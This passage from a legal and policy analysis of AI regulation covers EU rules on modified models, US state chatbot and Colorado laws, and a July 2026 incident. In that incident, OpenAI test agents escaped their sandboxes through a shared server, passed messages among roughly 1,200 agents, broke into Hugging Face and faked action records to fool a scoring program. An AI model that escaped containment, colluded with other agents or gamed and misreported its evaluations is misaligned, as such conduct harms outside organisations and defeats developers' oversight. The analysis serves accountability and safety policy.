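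| 8 × 10^25 | Another company adds 3 × 10^25 | Modifier becomes provider of a systemic-risk model | Total of 1.1 × 10^26; probably no frontier developer |

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had a more explicit rule. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Lighter fine-tuning would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty to guard against critical harm extended to derivatives. The rule would not have applied to the examples in the table, because their original models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but for larger models it would have made either the modifier or the original developer responsible. The burden would have fallen mainly on companies that publish their weights, since they would have had to take reasonable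 care against harm from versions made by others.

### Small changes with large effects

All these rules use the amount of computation as a rough indicator of how much a model has changed. Hacker and Holweg cite research showing that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly in ways the modifier did not expect. They also cite research on deliberate tampering, where a small intervention can do a lot of damage. They conclude that neither the size of the dataset nor the number of altered parameters can show that a change is harmless.

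In its April draft, the European Commission assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk. This assumption is compatible with the research, because a model can become less honest or more biased without making a large-scale catastrophe more likely. But the one-third rule also determines who must document the model under Article 53, and those duties are not limited to catastrophic risk. The change of 10^22 operations could alter how the hiring tool treats applicants without giving the software firm any duties as a model provider.

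The software firm would still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system. The Act's test for changes to such systems does not depend on computation. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a system already on the market becomes its provider. An employer that fine-tuned the finished hiring tool on its own records might take over the provider's duties after very little training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) advises companies to work out in advance which changes would trigger new obligations.

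### Measuring the change in behaviour

One alternative is to test how differently the model behaves after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways of doing this.

Their preferred method estimates a model's ability in four broad areas, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, before and after the change, then adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 4, 5, 3 and 4 and the modified model scores 4, 5, 4 and 6, the distance between them is 3. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded some threshold. When successive changes move each score in a consistent direction, their distances add up to the total distance from the original, so a company could not hide a large change by dividing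 it into small ones.

The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. If the observed agreement is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.7, κ is about 0.67. κ is 1 when the models always make the same choice and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. This method can detect narrower changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

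Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. Relying on these scores is a serious weakness for alignment, because a model could become deceptive or biased while remaining just as good at comprehension and reasoning, and its measured distance from the original would be close to zero. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that for future work.

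They also set no thresholds, which they consider a policy choice. Because testing every altered model would be burdensome, they discuss indicators that are easier to measure, such as cost, computation and the amount and variety of data. Regulators would first need experiments to show how well each indicator predicts changes in behaviour for each common type of modification. The one-third rule uses computation, but the Commission justifies the fraction by saying it expects behaviour to change significantly at that level, and it cites no such experiments.

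### Judging the kind of change and its risks

Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold of one-third of the original model's computation and add a short risk review, which they call consequence scanning. Either could make the modifier a provider. They were responding to the April draft, which they describe as using the one-third threshold. The draft's thresholds were fixed rather than relative, but the Commission later adopted the one-third rule, so their argument applies to the final guidelines.

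One approach normally treats modifications such as light fine-tuning, a new system prompt or a connection to a document database as insubstantial, and large-scale fine-tuning as substantial. A risk review can override these defaults. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not make a firm a provider, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear regulator might. Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would usually be acceptable, while fine-tuning on a small dataset known to contain serious bias could make the modifier a provider.

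This approach fits the evidence on small changes better than computation alone. Its main weakness is that the modifier carries out the review and has a strong incentive to find no major risk. A review based on the training data may also miss emergent misalignment, because the modifier does not expect that change.

Sun and colleagues object that Hacker and Holweg, like Pacchiardi and colleagues, try to decide whether someone has changed a model without first defining what the model includes. Under Sun and colleagues' component test, a system prompt is never part of the model, so a new prompt cannot create a new model, however dangerous the prompt is. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, and Hacker and Holweg themselves argue that most problems with a document database belong at the system level. But Sun and colleagues admit that their test does not determine when a parameter change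 is large enough to create a new model, which is what a modifier most needs to know.

Chin and Holtman proposed in 2025 that the provider of a new model should state the model's exact boundaries in its documentation. Sun and colleagues, including Chin, endorse the idea. This would help because companies label their products inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters in the product. With a declared boundary, the software firm would know whether replacing a filter counted as changing its supplier's model. But a provider could draw the boundary to suit itself, and the firm would still not know how much fine-tuning it could do.

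Lawmakers could also restrict fine-tuning before it happens. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring original developers to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of computation, or to vet customers before allowing it. A developer could enforce such rules through an API, but not after publishing the model's weights. A limit based on computation would also allow the small changes that are hardest to predict.

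### Which test results carry over

Suppose the software firm has fine-tuned the model using 10^22 operations and still has the supplier's documentation. The description of the original training data is still accurate but now incomplete. A finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability will probably hold after a small amount of fine-tuning on unrelated data. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. The finding is more reliable if the supplier also tested fine-tuned copies, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. Tests of the supplier's filters still apply only if the firm uses the same filters and they work equally well on the altered model's outputs.

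Test results about a model's propensities are the least safe to reuse. If the supplier found that its model treated applicants equally or reported its own mistakes, the firm should repeat those tests, since a small amount of training can reverse either result. The supplier cannot solve this by testing more thoroughly before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

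Hacker and Holweg propose that the original provider test its model under general conditions and that the modifier test the altered version in the setting where people will use it. The original version should also remain available, so that investigators can check whether it shows the same fault. If it does not, the modification or the way the modifier uses the model is the likely cause. This comparison would help a rejected applicant as well as the two companies, but it depends on the original provider not retiring the old version.

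Once the high-risk rules apply, EU law clearly requires the software firm to test its tool because the tool is used for hiring. The firm would have no such duty if it used the same fine-tuned model in an ordinary customer-service chatbot. On Orrick's reading, the supplier might be formally responsible for the fine-tuned model without knowing it exists.

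## The Hugging Face intrusion: does the law reach unreleased models?

A model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Most of a model provider's duties under the AI Act begin when it places the model on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered that model.

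### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents worked in sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep them off the internet) and that it had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents could install software through a shared internal server. They used this server to leave one another notes, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

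Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The main outside account of the intrusion is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts and messages. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

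Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. According to METR, this was a stronger motive than stealing answers. The agents recognised the attack was outside their task but joined in because they expected it to help the others.

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it. The account of motives depends more on the analysing agents' judgement than the counts of agents and messages do.

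OpenAI had several warnings before July:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes on the shared server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity.
- On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. An alert the next day led staff to the run, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it.
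- On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents made the server unavailable. Staff found an unauthorised account on it, took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents were on the internet again a day later, through the same kind of server.

### One model on sale and one that never was

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages do not show how much more likely the research model was to hack, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

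OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, but the version in the test ran without the filters applied to customers' requests. One agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. The research model was comparable in scale, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", but a week later described it as a prototype the company had never intended to release.

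Another unreleased model was involved in a separate episode on 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different later training.

### The case that the Act does not apply

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before that point. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a break-in is hard to describe as supply.

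Lawyers raised this objection in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development, and said the law's drafters had never envisaged such escapes.

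The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside its test environment. OpenAI could also cite Article 2(6), which exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

### The case that it does

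Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that the Act may cover models a company never releases and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The question is particularly important for AI that helps build its own successors, since much of that work happens inside the company.

Recital 97 gives this view some support. It says the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The conditions would have little purpose if every in-house model were already exempt. A model that writes training data for a commercial product might fail the first condition, and one that copies private data from another company might fail the second. METR did not investigate whether the research model would have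 contributed to OpenAI's products in this way. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so this argument would be stronger if the conditions appeared in Article 2.

The European Commission has described its position in two ways. It told Soares (2026) that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large initial training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Soares's article, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who considers it unsettled what the AI Office can do about a model that its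 developer is still testing.

The official's version is hard to reconcile with a duty to assess risk, because if the Act doesn't cover a prototype until it escapes, the developer had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape. If the duty existed all along, the escape is only evidence that the developer may have breached it.

The Commission's lifetime rule makes most sense for a model that eventually reaches the market, because a risk assessment that began on release day would come too late to influence training. The rule may also cover some research versions, since the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as GPT-5.6 Sol, it was arguably a version of a model already on sale. The two are comparable in scale, but that does not show that they share a training run, and OpenAI redacted some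 of METR's description of the research model's training. The model in the 19 July episode might count as a version of Astra for the same reason. But for a prototype that shares nothing with a commercial model, Scannell's reading fits the text better.

### Why this incident was reportable and another might not be

Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and note that the company did tell the AI Office about it. The simplest ground is that the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. The Code of Practice uses "model" broadly enough to include versions with fewer safeguards. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the report would have been due by about 25 July.

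If OpenAI had run the same test with the research model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same damage, because that model's agents carried out the main chain of break-ins. But OpenAI could have argued that no general-purpose model within the meaning of the Act was involved and that it had nothing to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the intrusion.

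A reportable incident must also have caused, directly or indirectly, one of the serious harms the Act lists. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's own cloud on 19 July ran on an unreleased model, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. A regulator would learn a lot from the episode, but OpenAI would have good arguments for not reporting it. The same applies to the takeover of the shared server in June, which was the clearest warning of what happened in July.

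The Commission seems to interpret the duty more broadly. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software packages. If that report was mandatory, the duty covers incidents less damaging than the one at Hugging Face.

### Two sets of requests from the AI Office

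The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack ended. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Soares, the Office asked how providers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release.

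The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI may therefore not have received a request.

On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. An Anthropic model under test had gained access to three such organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

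Readers can easily mistake these for the August requests, because the coverage quotes a speech that Virkkunen gave in Dublin the same day. Virkkunen said that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which were the August topics. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen named neither company in the speech. On 9 October Virkkunen had said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The speech is therefore good evidence about the August requests but weak evidence about any later ones.

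A Bloomberg report of 4 December gives better evidence of a second set of requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, describing requests sent in October that sought more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The office is unlikely to have put those questions to 30 companies. The questions also fit the theory that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The October requests were probably separate, but this conclusion depends on unnamed sources, and the exact date is uncertain.

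Bloomberg also reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis would concern the company's conduct as much as the model.

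The AI Office can impose fines and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those last three powers are of little use against a model that was never on the market. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He thinks regulators should specify precautions, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

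### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 avoids part of the EU's difficulty because a model can count as a frontier model through its training compute alone, even if nobody outside the company uses it. The framework that a large developer publishes must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of such models. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's RAISE Act imposes an equivalent duty from 1 January 2027, with summaries sent to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

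If OpenAI's research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, its internal use fell under SB 53 before July. Even so, a summary might not have mentioned the danger, because agents that cheat on a test by breaking into another company may not seem likely to cause deaths or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The duty also covers only assessments the company actually makes. A summary at the start of July could have described the notes on the server and the alert of 27 June. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication, so they could not have reported the risk.

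The attack may also have met one part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. The agents were testing ways to fool the scoring program and did not seem to be trying to fool people, so a court would have to decide whether an automated scorer counts as one of the developer's controls. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour probably would not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that the faked records did not demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk.

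### What each possible unit would have shown beforehand

After the attack, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffolding and system prompt from OpenAI's products. A regulator who saw only the product results could have been falsely reassured that the model rarely behaved this way.

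After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs. It found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more often, which some tasks had rewarded, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased sharply. These records existed before the attack, but by the time OpenAI reviewed them, it knew what to look for. A duty to examine the records during training would have produced better alignment evidence than another test of the finished model.

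An inspection of the test environment would have come closest to finding the cause. It would have drawn on security tests of the sandbox, network logs and a check of the benchmark. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could have removed many of the impossible tasks with little effort. Security tests might have missed the flaw that the agents used in July, because nobody knew about it, but the logs already showed that agents had broken through the same server in May and June. Virkkunen's description of the August requests suggests that the AI Office already considers the test environment part of a model provider's responsibilities.

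Tests of single agents would have missed much of what happened. METR judged that one agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved what the group did, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. To see this in advance, OpenAI would have had to give many agents impossible tasks and a shared server, then study their messages. The Code already lists collusion with other AI systems as a propensity that can create systemic risk, but a group of agents is a poor unit for a legal duty. This group formed from tens of thousands of agents without anyone planning it, and its only owner was OpenAI.

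OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so a description of its monitoring tools would have looked adequate. The weakness was in how people responded to the alerts. Evidence about the company would have shown who received each alert, who could stop a test and why the tests resumed on 7 July. If a rule had required any sandbox escape to halt the test until someone outside the team approved a restart, the run would have stopped in June.

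For this incident, it seems best to place the duty on the company and require evidence about the test environment. The law could require developers to report every escape from a sandbox, even if it caused no harm and the model was not for sale. Under such a rule, a regulator would have heard about agents reaching the internet more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. In the EU, the regulator could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests, but could not yet have fined the company for refusing.

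## State laws on chatbots and high-risk systems

Many US state laws apply to the chatbots people talk to and the software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Customers use these systems, unlike the test environment where the Hugging Face intrusion began. Unlike the frontier laws in California and New York, these laws do not depend on training compute, so a company can have duties under them without having trained a model.

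### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, voice assistants that form no lasting relationship with the user, and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

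A chatbot can meet this definition even if nobody sells it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect the rules to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may find it hard to tell whether repeated conversations amount to a sustained relationship. The answer could depend on configuration, because a chatbot that keeps no information about users after a conversation ends may be outside the law, while one that uses the same model with a database of past conversations may be covered.

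The duties fall on the operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. OpenAI can be an operator because it offers ChatGPT to the public, but so can a small firm that pays for access to someone else's model. Eichen, writing for the IAPP, finds that all the state chatbot laws likewise hold whoever offers the chatbot to the public responsible, whichever model it runs on.

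An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI;
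- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

These alignment duties are much more concrete than those in the frontier laws. A tester can check many of them by holding a few hundred scripted conversations with the app, without seeing the weights. But the suicide rule requires the operator to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee that it works, so a single harmful reply would not necessarily break the law.

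Another California bill, AB 1064 (2025), would have set a stricter standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), it would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Operators would have struggled to meet a standard based on a chatbot's capabilities, because a determined user can often get a language model to do things it normally avoids.

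From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish these data. Referral counts will be hard to interpret because operators need not report how many users expressed suicidal thoughts or how often the chatbot missed them. A rise from 200 referrals to 400 could mean that detection improved, the app gained users or more users were in distress.

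Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages. The damages are the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 gives users no such remedy.

### Adam's Law and the other states

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws amending SB 243. The larger, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Raine had received tips from ChatGPT and that OpenAI supported the law.

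Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a longer set, most of which apply from 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong explain that operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator can avoid most of the other duties by excluding children. Otherwise, it must turn off persistent memory by default and maintain a crisis protocol for children. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

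The operator must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment covers the chatbot's design, configuration and operation, and summarises the results of any evaluations of the listed harms. Independent auditors will then check whether the operator has adopted policies to comply with the law and followed them. The audit therefore provides evidence largely about the organisation, unlike the risk assessment, which provides evidence about a configured system. The lead auditor certifies the audit results under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General can obtain the report for cause.

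Tobey and colleagues note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other US companion chatbot law requires the assessment or the audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can sue the operator. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to public authorities.

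Some of the behaviour that worries legislators starts in the model. The committee's analysis traces sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, to the training stage in which developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful. It cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. An operator can write a firmer system prompt or filter the replies, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

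It still makes sense to give these duties to the operator, which chooses the chatbot's personality, decides what the chatbot remembers, and may know that a user is 14. The model's developer may know none of this, and the same model might be harmless in a coding tool.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 states with companion chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025, and requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, New York requires regular reminders to users of all ages that they are talking to an AI. The New York law has no reporting duty, and the state's attorney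 general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation.

Chatbot laws due in 2027 in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska will cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. Laws due the same year in Oregon and Washington will let individuals sue for statutory damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

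### What is left of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The 2024 act defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job, a home or a loan. A developer was a company doing business in Colorado that built or substantially modified an AI system, and a deployer was one that used a high-risk system. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

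The Colorado AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the legislature postponed it to 30 June, and the act drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a pending challenge by xAI could delay the new law too.

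| | 2024 act, never in force | SB 26-189, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Assessing risks | Impact assessments and a risk management policy | Neither |
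| Warning others about risks | Reports to the Attorney General and information for deployers | Information for deployers only |
| People affected | Notice, reasons, correction and appeal | Notice, explanation, correction and human review |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* would cover the recruitment tool if its rankings affected who got the job and were more than a trivial factor. The employer, as deployer, would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the tool's version number and developer. The applicant could also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

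The software firm, as developer, must tell the employer about the tool's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations and risks. Covering only known problems weakens this duty considerably, because a firm can avoid having to disclose bias by never testing for it. The new law also drops impact assessments, so nobody has to produce evidence about whether the tool tends to favour some applicants over others.

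A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law. If the developer and the deployer were both at fault, the court must divide responsibility between them in proportion to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other.

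Only the Attorney General can enforce the new disclosure duties, and until 2030 must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first year, which suggests it expects few investigations.

The company that made the underlying model may have no duties. A component maker counts as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to be part of such a tool, but not if someone builds the component in without its actual knowledge. A company that sells general API access could argue that it had no particular use in mind. General chatbots are also exempt if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their acceptable use policy forbids that use. If an employer asked one to rank applicants, the exemption would not apply because the employer intended that use. The employer would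 then probably have a deployer's duties, but no developer would have to inform it.

California has regulated a narrower set of workplace decisions. SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey and colleagues describe the bill as requiring a person to corroborate the system's output when an employer relies primarily on it. Here too, the duty depends on how the employer uses the system, whichever model it contains.

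### An update to someone else's model

Suppose a firm with eight employees runs a companion app in California. The firm writes the character's personality in a system prompt and stores memories of past conversations in its own database. The replies come from another company's model through an API. After the supplier updates the model, users complain that the character now agrees with everything they say, including their most hopeless remarks about themselves.

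The firm can test the finished app by running the same scripted conversations before and after the update and comparing the results. Suppose that in 500 conversations where a user hints at suicide, the app failed to refer the user to a crisis service 10 times before the update and 45 times after it. That increase, from 2% to 9%, is too large to attribute to chance. The scripts should include long conversations and stored memories, since a companion app may behave differently with someone who has used it for months.

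The firm could fix part of the problem itself by adding a separate classifier that reads each message and shows the crisis notice regardless of the model's reply, so that the notice no longer depends on the supplier. Filtering out harmful replies is harder, because a sentence that sounds kind in one conversation may encourage self-harm in another.

What the firm cannot learn from these tests is why the behaviour changed. The supplier may have retrained the model, altered a filter or added hidden instructions of its own. To find out, and to prepare for the next update, the firm would need to ask its supplier for:

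- notice before each update, with a description of what will change;
- a fixed version of the model that stays available long enough to compare it with the new one;
- the supplier's own test results for conversations about self-harm, including long ones;
- records of any crisis messages that the supplier's filters produce, so that the firm can count them in its annual report.

SB 243 does not require the supplier to provide any of this. The firm is the operator because it makes the companion chatbot available to users, while the supplier makes its model available to the firm. An injured user would sue the firm under SB 243, even if the supplier's update caused the problem. Bass, Berry & Sims advises that operators will probably need to talk to their vendors about logging and may have to amend their contracts. A firm with eight employees may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company,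 and SB 243 does not give it more.

Other laws help only a little. If the supplier is a large frontier developer, SB 53 may require a public report on the new model, but the law's risk assessments concern catastrophes rather than individual users in distress. A court might hold the supplier responsible under ordinary liability law, but only after someone has been hurt.

Colorado's SB 26-189 comes close to the rule the firm needs. Developers must notify deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time, which includes notice of changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the tool's performance. Developers must also keep records such as version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years. But the rule applies only to tools for consequential decisions, so it does not cover a companion app. Even for the recruitment tool, the notice goes from the developer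 to the employer. The act does not clearly require the model company to notify the software firm, which is best placed to retest the tool.

The supplier's silence would be a bigger problem for the firm once Adam's Law applies in full. If the firm admits children, it must complete a risk assessment before it offers them a substantially modified chatbot. A change of model could well count as a substantial modification, even if the firm changed nothing itself. But if the supplier replaces the model overnight, children will be talking to the new version before the firm can assess it. To be sure of complying, the firm needs a contract that lets it stay on the old version until it has finished the assessment.

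It could also run an open-weight model on machines it controls. Nobody else could then change its copy, but it would have to supply its own safeguards.

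## Technical standards: what a certificate covers

The companion-app firm might ask its supplier for evidence that the new model behaves well, and receive a certificate instead of test results. These certificates are based on technical standards, which are documents in which expert committees describe an agreed way of doing something. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, but some laws refer to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Colorado's repealed 2024 act would have given a defence to companies that found and fixed their own violations while following a recognised risk-management framework.

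The main standards and guides for AI apply to different things, and few of them lead to an outside check:

| Standard or guide | What it applies to | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | An outside certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate |
| EN 18286 (EU) | A provider's procedures for its high-risk systems | Usually the provider |
| EU drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity | High-risk systems | Usually the provider |
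| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | AI systems and the organisations that build or use them | Nobody is required to |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Misuse of the most capable models | Nobody is required to |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company

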